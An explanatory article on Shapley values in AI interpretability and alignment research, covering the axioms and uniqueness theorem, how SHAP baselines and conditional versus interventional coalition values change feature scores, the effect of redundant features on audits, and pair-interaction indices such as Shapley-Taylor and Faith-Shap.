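# Shapley values in AI alignment research: how they split credit, and when their axioms mislead

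## What is the Shapley value, and what do its axioms require?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the people or things that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which starts from what each group of players could achieve together and works out what each player should receive. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats it as mainly normative, meaning that it is more a recommendation about who deserves what than a prediction of how a negotiation would end.

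Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and to check that they do, have borrowed the rule because they face a similar problem. An AI system produces one result, such as an answer or a finished task, from many contributors. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a harmful answer, or which part of a good answer to reward, needs a separate number for each contributor, but the result doesn't include these numbers. If an answer depended on both an instruction and a fact, neither would have produced any of it alone, so no part of the answer can be credited only to the fact.

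### From coalitions to a formula

The players are the contributors, numbered 1 to $n$, and $N$ is the set of all players. A coalition is any subset of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. The coalition value $v(S)$ is a number that measures the result when only the players in $S$ take part. Player $i$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

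The difficulty is that a player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there. The Shapley value handles this by averaging. Let the players enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely, and credit each player with the change at the moment of entry:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orderings $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the ordering. Many orderings put the same players ahead of $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

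$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that doesn't include $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players ahead of $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those behind. Each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ has a total weight of $1/n$, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, the one coalition of all nine others has weight 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four has weight 1/1260.

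Calculating the Shapley value exactly generally requires the values of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ players, which is more than a million for 20 players. For large problems, researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample.

### Three players, six orderings

Suppose there are three players, A, B and C. The coalition value is 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other coalition. So A is indispensable but needs a partner, and either partner will do. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, has a market with this structure: A owns a left glove, B and C own a right glove each, a pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. The marginal contributions are:

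| Order of entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The sum over coalitions gives the same value, 2/3. A adds 0 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 1 to {B} and 1 to {C} (weight 1/6 each), and 1 to {B, C} (weight 1/3).

Shapley also tabulated larger markets. With eight right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets 0.889 and each owner of a right glove gets 0.014. A competitive price would leave the owners of right gloves with nothing. The Shapley value gives them a little because each of them completes the pair in some orderings.

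Leave-one-out scores each player by how much value is lost when only that player is removed from the full set, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. It takes much less computation than the Shapley value. In the same game, A gets 1 because B and C achieve nothing without A. B gets 0 because A and C manage without B, and C gets 0 for the same reason. Read as contributions, these scores would imply that neither B nor C mattered, even though removing both reduces the value to 0. Leave-one-out uses only one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley sum, the one where the player enters last.

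Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit in total. In another of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a field and peasants supply the labour. With two peasants, if one can do all the work, the game is the same as A-B-C. If instead one peasant produces a crop of 1 and two produce a crop of 2, leave-one-out gives each peasant 1 and the landlord 2, a total of 4 for a crop of 2. The landlord's Shapley value is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, and each peasant's is 1/2. Shapley compared his value with a wage equal to what one more labourer adds at full production, and noted that the wage could be higher or lower, depending on the shape of the production curve.

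Leave-one-out is still the right method for finding out what happens if B alone drops out. In that case nothing changes, and B's Shapley value of 1/6 would mislead. No single removal in this game changes anything by 1/6, because that figure is an average over situations, most of which never arose.

### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Why this average and not some other? Shapley's argument was to write down properties that a rule $\phi$ ought to have and to prove that only one rule has them all. In the form now usual there are four:

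- Efficiency: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The shares add up to the value of the full set, minus that of the empty set.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A player who never changes anything gets nothing. (Many texts call this the dummy axiom.)
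- Additivity: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$, where $(v+w)(S) = v(S) + w(S)$. A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the shares in each.

The efficiency axiom requires only that the shares add up to the value of the full set. It does not imply that the full set is the best coalition to form, and Serrano remarks that, strictly, the axiom should have another name.

One of his examples shows what symmetry and the null player axiom do. In a parliament of 100 seats, where 51 votes pass a law, two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one each. Any two of the three biggest parties make a majority, so by symmetry the party with 5 seats gets the same score as each party with 46, which is 1/3. The one-seat parties never turn a losing side into a winning one, so by the null player axiom they get 0. A party's score depends on how it can change the result, which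 may have little to do with its size.

In the A-B-C game, the first three axioms do not determine the split. Symmetry gives B and C the same share, $x$, and efficiency leaves A with $1 - 2x$. The null player axiom adds no constraint because the game has no null player. Any $x$, including the 0 from leave-one-out, therefore satisfies all three axioms. Additivity is needed to single out $x = 1/6$.

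The proof of the theorem shows how. For any non-empty coalition $T$, let $u_T$ be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Multiply this game by a constant $c$. Players outside $T$ are null players and get 0, while the members of $T$ are interchangeable, so efficiency gives each of them $c/|T|$. Now, every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of such games in exactly one way:

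$$v = \sum_{T} d(T)\,u_T, \qquad d(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

The number $d(T)$ is the part of $v(T)$ that smaller coalitions do not already account for. Additivity lets us add up the shares from the pieces, so the only rule that can satisfy the axioms gives player $i$ the sum of $d(T)/|T|$ over all coalitions $T$ that include $i$. The average over orderings does satisfy the axioms. For example, efficiency holds because the marginal contributions within any single ordering add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the players' averages do too.

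For A-B-C the pieces are $v = u_{AB} + u_{AC} - u_{ABC}$. A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The last piece is negative because B and C duplicate each other, so the first two pieces count the same dollar twice. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give this as an alternative reading of the Shapley value, in which each coalition earns a "dividend" $d(T)$, positive or negative, and its members split it equally.

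### How much the theorem settles

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, but the theorem doesn't show that a rule should satisfy all four. Leave-one-out, for example, satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, and fails only efficiency. If a researcher doesn't need the scores to add up to the total value, the theorem is no reason to reject leave-one-out. The same applies to other rules that give up an axiom the researcher doesn't need.

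Additivity has drawn the most suspicion. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a critique of the rule's use in machine learning, quote game theorists who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The worry is that two games played together may contain something that neither contains alone. Suppose one game pays 1 to A and B jointly, and another pays 1 to A and C jointly. An even split looks fair in each game separately. But when the games are played at once, B and C have a reason to band together, since A earns nothing if both refuse. Additivity rules out any adjustment for this, so A still gets 1 and the other two get 1/2 each.

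This objection is much weaker when the players are parts of a machine-learning problem, because input features don't bargain. There is even a decent case for additivity there. Kumar and colleagues consider a rule that gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else, which satisfies every axiom except additivity. Suppose a model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ from two independent inputs, each one unit above its average. The Shapley value credits the inputs with 3 and 1, matching the coefficients, while the equal split gives 2 and 2, which is useless. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to get sensible numbers for this kind of model, but they object that the Shapley value becomes just as uninformative when a model multiplies its inputs instead of adding them.

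Rejecting additivity is also not enough to reject the Shapley value. Serrano, who thinks additivity has the least normative content of the four axioms, reports a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young that replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with a condition called marginality: if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the player's share must be the same in both. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. So someone who rejects the Shapley value because of additivity must also reject marginality, efficiency or symmetry. Marginality is harder to dismiss than additivity because it bases each player's share on what that player adds.

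Il Idrissi and colleagues make a different criticism, which is probably the more important one for AI research. The axioms constrain how a rule turns coalition values into scores but not where those values come from, and no way of averaging can repair a badly chosen $v$. Of the four axioms, they consider only efficiency critical for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study.

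### Three choices the formula leaves open

In the glove market, it is obvious that the players are the traders, that $v$ is measured in dollars, and that an absent player is a trader who doesn't trade. A researcher who applies the formula to an AI system has to decide who the players are, what $v$ measures, and what it means for a player to be absent.

Shapley values depend on how the players are defined. In the example above, merging B and C into a single player lowers A's share from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the gloves are the same. The merged player gets 1/2, while B and C got a total of 1/3 as separate players.

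Choosing $v$ includes choosing its scale. For example, a word might raise the probability that a model gives a certain answer from 0.001 to 0.01. If $v$ is that probability, the word adds only 0.009. If $v$ is the logarithm of that probability, the word adds as much as one that raises the probability from 0.1 to 1.

Absence is the least natural of the three, since most models can't run with part of their input missing. A baseline, such as an average value or blank text, has to replace the missing player. Changing the baseline doesn't affect $v(N)$, because no player is absent from the full set, but it can change the value of every smaller coalition, including the empty one, and therefore the total to be shared, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley value satisfies efficiency with any baseline, so efficiency is no reason to prefer one baseline over another.

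Most of the uses in alignment research involve language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and it reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often train it further with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences that gives each finished response a single score. An agent is a system that takes actions of its own towards a goal, and several agents can work as a team. The main applications fill in the three choices roughly like this:

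| Use | Players | Coalition value | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a prediction (the SHAP family of methods) | Input features | The model's output | Values drawn from other data |
| Explaining a language model's answer | Words or tokens of the prompt | Probability of the answer | Deleted or blank text |
| Locating a behaviour inside a network | Network components | Performance on a task | Component output set to zero or an average |
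| Spreading a reward over a response | Tokens or longer stretches of text | The reward model's score | Text cut from the response |
| Tracing behaviour to training data (Data Shapley) | Training examples | Performance of the trained model | Example left out of training |
| Credit and blame in a team | Agents | The team's result | Agent removed or replaced by a default |

Training examples are the closest match to the traders with gloves, because a developer can actually leave an example out, but finding the value of each coalition then requires a training run.

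## How do the baseline and the list of players change the scores?

A model trained on age, income and postcode needs a value for all three to run, so a researcher who uses the Shapley value to explain one of its predictions needs a stand-in value for each feature left out. The scores can depend heavily on those stand-ins and on which features the researcher lists as players.

### How SHAP makes a prediction into a game

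*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which explains one prediction at a time. The players are the input's features, and the coalition value $v(S)$ is the expected output of the model $f$ when only the features in $S$ are known. This is the prediction $f(x)$ when all features are known and the average output $E[f(X)]$ when none are, where $X$ is a random input from the data. By efficiency, the scores add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. If a model predicts a 28% risk of default for one loan applicant and 14% on average, SHAP divides the 14-percentage-point difference among that applicant's features.

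An older method, which Lundberg and Lee also describe, retrains the model on every subset of the features. That takes up to $2^n$ training runs, and the scores then describe a whole collection of models instead of the one in use. SHAP keeps the model fixed and averages its output over possible values of the missing features. There are two main ways to do this. Write $x_S$ for the values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the missing ones:

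$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The conditional value averages over inputs that match the known features. The interventional value draws the missing features from the data regardless of the known ones. If the known feature is an applicant's age, 70, and the missing feature is employment status, the conditional value uses the employment status of other 70-year-olds, while the interventional value uses that of applicants of all ages.

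Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional value. A cruder approximation also assumes that the model is linear, and sets each missing feature to its average. The conditional and interventional values are equal when the features are independent, but real features are usually correlated, so the definition and its approximation can give quite different scores.

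### The same product with different baselines

The simplest way to fill in the missing features is to use one fixed baseline $x'$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 for the input (2, 3).

| Baseline | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
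| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the baseline (1, 1), $x_1$ adds 1 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second, while $x_2$ adds 2 if it enters first and 4 if it enters second. Their averages are 2 and 3. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature adds nothing if it enters first and 6 if it enters second, so each gets 3. All three rows are correct, because each divides the difference between 6 and the output at a different baseline.

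In the last row, $x_1$ gets a score of 0 because its value equals its baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests using this on purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, one can choose a baseline of the same age, so that age gets a score of 0 and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But a lender could do the same to hide discrimination. If the baseline for every rejected woman is also a woman, sex gets a score of 0 however much the model penalises women.

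Researchers often draw many baselines from a set of records, which SHAP users call the background data. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) use additivity to show that the resulting interventional scores are the average of the scores for each baseline. In the example, if (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, the scores are 2.5 and 3. Using the average baseline, (0.5, 0.5), gives 2.625 and 3.125 instead.

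Merrick and Taly read the scores as explaining why a model gave one output rather than the outputs it gives for the baselines. In their example, a model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. With all applicants as the baselines, recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the baselines, recently opened accounts still came first, at 0.11, but the other three scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The applicant presumably wants the second comparison, since the first includes other people whom the model rejected.

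A careless choice of baseline can produce nonsensical scores. In a model of people's incomes, Merrick and Taly drew the value of every missing feature uniformly from its range. For a person with no capital gains, that feature then got a score of −0.79, nearly all of the credit. Over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains either, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero. Averaging over sensible baselines can also mislead. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. Against more than 60% of the individual baselines, it had the largest score of any feature, ignoring sign.

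### Credit for a feature that the model never uses

The choice between conditional and interventional values matters most when features are correlated. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company that uses a model to recommend applicants. Half of the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. The model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between gender and lifting ability.

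| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Good at lifting | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of male** | **0.05** | **0.10** |
| **Score of good at lifting** | **0.05** | **0.00** |

All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. Conditional Shapley values therefore give lifting half the credit, even though the model doesn't use it. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination could conclude that it relies equally on sex and ability.

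This result doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the coalition value $v$, and learning that an applicant lifts well changes the conditional $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi object that people want the axioms to hold for the model $f$, while Shapley's theorem guarantees them only for $v$. They restate the axioms for $f$ and add two: changing a feature's units must not change its score, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms. This gives a guarantee for $f$, but the theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose one.

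Interventional values always give 0 to a feature that the model ignores, but they can still be surprising. Suppose the company's model recommends only men who lift well. It treats its two inputs identically, and both equal 1 for a man who lifts well. Yet being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because 90% of applicants are men and only 50% lift well. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends this kind of asymmetry on the grounds that the value further from its average explains more of the deviation from the average output. That seems right as an account of the deviation, but an auditor could easily misread the 0.05 as negligible, though the rule excludes every woman. For a woman who lifts well, the same calculation gives sex −0.7.

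### Impossible inputs

Interventional values have their own drawback, which is that they can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third always being the product of the other two. Take the input (2, 3, 6). To find the value of the coalition of the first two features, one keeps 2 and 3 and draws the third from the data, which might give (2, 3, −1). No real input looks like this, so the model was not trained to produce a sensible output for it, but the output still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues conclude that interventional scores depend on properties of the model that are irrelevant to what it learned from its data. Developers can even build a model that discriminates on real inputs but looks fair when scored this way, because it behaves differently on the artificial ones.

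Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating how the features depend on each other, for up to $2^n$ coalitions. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the training records that match the known feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give every feature the same score, whatever the model does. If no other record shares any of the input's feature values, the only matching record is the input itself, so every coalition except the empty one has the value $f(x)$. The first feature to enter then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders splits it equally.

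Sundararajan and Najmi also tested a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients, that used only three of the data's ten features. All seven unused features got non-zero conditional scores. One remedy is to average over records that nearly match, but the scores changed with the definition of "nearly", and they found no clear way to choose it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) seeks better estimates by using models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Better estimates would fix the numerical problem, but an unused feature would still get credit.

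### Describing the function or describing the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional value is the right one in principle. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. The interventional value measures what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the others as they were. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was correct, and the mistake was in their definition. Janzing and colleagues also report experiments with linear models, in which interventional scores came closer to the truth. These experiments add little to the argument, because the "truth" they used was each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional score for a linear model.

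The main argument for conditional values is that they can reveal proxies. A lender may remove ethnicity from its model but keep postcode, which carries much of the same information. Ethnicity then correctly gets an interventional score of 0, since the model has no such input. Its conditional score can still be large, and an auditor could see from it that the decisions track ethnicity.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health records from 25,535 people to demonstrate the effect. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of players, it got a substantial conditional score even though the model had no access to it, and the scores of the other features fell. They note that an auditor could also find proxies with ordinary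 correlation analysis. A conditional score doesn't distinguish a proxy that the model exploits from a feature that merely correlates with the real cause, as lifting did in the hiring example.

Chen and colleagues think that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they ran one experiment in favor of each. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by score and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional scores. In the second, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes, plus noise, and fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. The gene experiment is more informative, because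 for a linear model the interventional score directly measures what the loan experiment tested, which is the effect of setting a feature to its average.

The right choice between interventional and conditional values seems to depend mostly on what an auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model computes should use interventional values, and one who wants to know whether its decisions track a protected trait can use conditional values. Neither predicts what would happen if a person changed something in real life, because one change can cause others. Getting a degree, for example, may also raise income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a third kind of coalition value that includes these effects. It requires causal knowledge about the features, as do asymmetric Shapley values, which restrict the orders in which features can join a coalition.

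### What happens when a feature has a copy

Suppose features A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the model's average output is 0. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

If we add a third feature, C, that always equals B, the model's decisions don't change. But with conditional values, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so this is the A-B-C game from the previous section, where A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each.

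Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula. Without the copy, A enters before B in half of the orders. With the copy, A comes before both B and C in only a third of them, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_\emptyset + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_B \quad\text{becomes}\quad \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta_\emptyset + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta_B,$$

where $\Delta_\emptyset$ is what A adds alone and $\Delta_B$ is what it adds when B or its copy is already there. Here $\Delta_\emptyset = 0$ and $\Delta_B = 1$. With $k$ identical versions of B, A gets $k/(k+1)$ and the versions share the rest. Ten versions would leave each with less than 0.01.

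Interventional values don't fully escape this. Three models can agree on every real input, where B and C are equal, and still get different scores because they differ on the impossible inputs where B and C are unequal:

| Coalition value | Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Any of the three below | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Interventional | A times B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interventional | A times the average of B and C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
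| Interventional | A times the larger of B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

An audit's result can therefore depend on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues suppose that B is a sensitive trait and C is an innocuous feature perfectly correlated with it. With conditional values, the sensitive trait scores 1/2 if the auditor lists only A and B, but 1/6 if the auditor also lists C. A company could lower the reported score by adding redundant columns, so a rule such as "no protected trait may score above 0.2" would mean little unless it also fixed the list of players.

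Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, find the same problem when the coalition value measures how well a set of features predicts an outcome across a whole population. If the outcome depends on one feature that has many perfect copies, that feature's Shapley value is close to 0, and each copy gets the same value even though the outcome doesn't depend on the copies. They reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features, because splitting credit among those features is still misleading. Leave-one-out does no better, because it gives a feature with a perfect copy exactly 0.

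Merging B and C into a single player restores the equal split, which works well for exact copies. When features are only partly correlated, someone has to decide which ones to group, and that choice also changes the scores.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Most recent work no longer looks for one correct baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every local additive method makes assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical systems, recommends choosing the baseline case by case and publishing it with the scores. Zero can represent absence for some physical quantities, but a density of zero may be invalid, and an average is then better. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025)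 selects background records that resemble the anomaly under study, so the scores explain how it differs from similar cases. The right choice is even less obvious for text, where the baseline often consists of deleted or blank words.

According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training set or the full dataset as background data makes little difference if their distributions are similar, but heavily skewed or manipulated background data can distort the scores substantially. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a new background sample changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently.

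Grouping features may make scores less sensitive to the baseline. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) used groups of related features over stretches of time as players, and changed the background data ten times for one case in each of four datasets. Its scores stayed very similar, while those of KernelSHAP, the standard method with single features as players, varied most. The test covered only four cases, though, and stable scores can still fail to measure what a researcher wants to know.

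*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tested whether a fast method could reproduce the exact Shapley values for each of three baselines, and the method did this well. The paper reports that its Shapley values are robust to the choice of baseline, but it didn't compare the scores for one baseline with those for another. The coalition values changed a great deal, with their standard deviation going from about 0.2 with an average baseline to 6.5 with a baseline of ones.

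The way missing features are replaced also affects the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differed only in this respect. The study covered 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Several versions did make reviewers more confident. The odds of reporting higher confidence rose by a factor of 1.58 with conditional values and 1.49 with an average baseline. With the usual interventional values, the factor was only 1.11, which was not statistically significant.

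## What does one score per player hide when players interact?

A Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions, and very different contributions can have the same average. This problem arises with as few as two players, even when nobody disputes the baseline or the list of players.

Suppose a prompt contains two suspicious passages, and $v$ is 1 if the model gives a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the AND game, the harmful answer appears only when both passages are present. In the OR game, either passage is enough. In the exclusive-or game, either passage alone produces the harmful answer, but both together do not.

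| Game | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values | Effect of deleting one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | The harmful answer stops |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | Nothing changes |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | The harmful answer appears |

The AND and OR games have the same scores, but deleting one passage fixes the problem in the AND game and does nothing in the OR game. The scores in the exclusive-or game are even more misleading. Each passage adds 1 if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, so both average to 0, as if neither passage mattered. The converse of the null player axiom is false, so a player with a score of 0 may still change the outcome a lot.

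### Equal shares of every joint effect

The uniqueness proof in the first section split a game into one piece for each coalition and shared each piece equally among the coalition's members. The sizes $d(T)$ of these pieces are known as Harsanyi dividends, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, so a player's score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

A single player's dividend is what that player achieves alone. A pair's dividend is what the two achieve together, minus their individual dividends.

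| Game | $d(\{1\})$ | $d(\{2\})$ | $d(\{1,2\})$ | Score of each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The joint dividend is positive when the two players need each other and negative when they duplicate or obstruct each other. The Shapley value adds half of it to each player's individual dividend, so the scores alone don't show whether the joint dividend was positive or negative.

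Symmetry forces the equal division within each piece, and additivity keeps it equal whatever the players achieve elsewhere. For example, suppose player 1 achieves 3 alone, player 2 achieves 1 alone, and together they achieve 8. The joint dividend is 4. It might seem reasonable to divide it in the ratio 3 to 1, for totals of 6 and 2. The Shapley value has to split it evenly, for totals of 5 and 3. (Other rules, which Il Idrissi and colleagues group together as the Harsanyi set, allow unequal shares.)

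Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley scores for models that multiply their inputs. Their example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the expected output is 0, so only the full set has a dividend, and every feature gets $f(x)/d$ whatever its value. For the input (10, 0.5), the output is 5 and each feature gets 2.5, even though raising the first feature by 1 would add 0.5 to the output and raising the second by 1 would add 10.

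The scores therefore don't show which change to the input would alter the prediction most. The equal split is still a reasonable measure of how necessary each feature is, because the expected output falls to 0 if either one is missing.

### Counting what the scores leave out

With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, a game on $n$ players consists of $2^n - 1$ numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and the Shapley value reduces them to $n$ scores. Because the scores are linear in the coalition values, there are $2^n - 1 - n$ independent ways to change the game without changing any score. With two players, the only way is to raise or lower $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ by the same amount. Raising both by 1 turns the AND game into the OR game, and it turns the game in which every coalition is worth 0 into the exclusive-or game. There are 1,013 independent ways for 10 players and 1,048,555 for 20.

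Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this count in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* to show that no procedure can recover an arbitrary game from its Shapley values. They are concerned that the training examples with the highest scores may not work well together, but the argument applies to any kind of player.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

One remedy is to report interactions alongside the individual scores. Reporting every dividend would mean $2^n - 1$ numbers, so most methods stop at groups of some maximum size, such as pairs, and need a way to handle the effects of larger groups. The four axioms don't settle how to do this, because their natural extensions to groups no longer single out one rule (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*).

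Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, add an axiom that keeps the effects of larger groups out of all scores except those for the maximum group size. If that size is two, each player's own score is what the player achieves alone, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The score of a pair is the average, over all orders of entry, of

$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T),$$

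where $T$ is the set of players who enter before both $i$ and $j$. This is how much the presence of one changes the marginal contribution of the other. For two players, the index gives exactly the dividends in the table above, so it tells the three games apart.

The older Shapley interaction index gives scores that don't add up to the total. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare it with the Shapley-Taylor index on a model that adds three yes-or-no features and a bonus of $c$ when all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, so the pair scores total $3c/2$ when the bonus is only $c$.

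Calculating the Shapley-Taylor index exactly requires the values of all $2^n$ coalitions. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected a few influential words with a method that needs less computation, then looked for interactions only among those words. In a model that rates movie reviews, they found an interaction worth 0.778 of the total change in the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", where one word negates another. This shortcut can miss the exclusive-or pattern, though, because a word that matters only in combination may not seem influential on its own.

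Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose we want one number per player such that the numbers in any coalition add up to roughly that coalition's value. We could fit them by regression, minimizing the squared errors with a weight on each coalition $S$ proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and requiring an exact fit for the empty and full sets. The solution is the Shapley value. Faith-Shap runs the same regression with extra terms for pairs, or for groups up to any chosen size. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only rule of this regression type that satisfies the extended versions of all four axioms.

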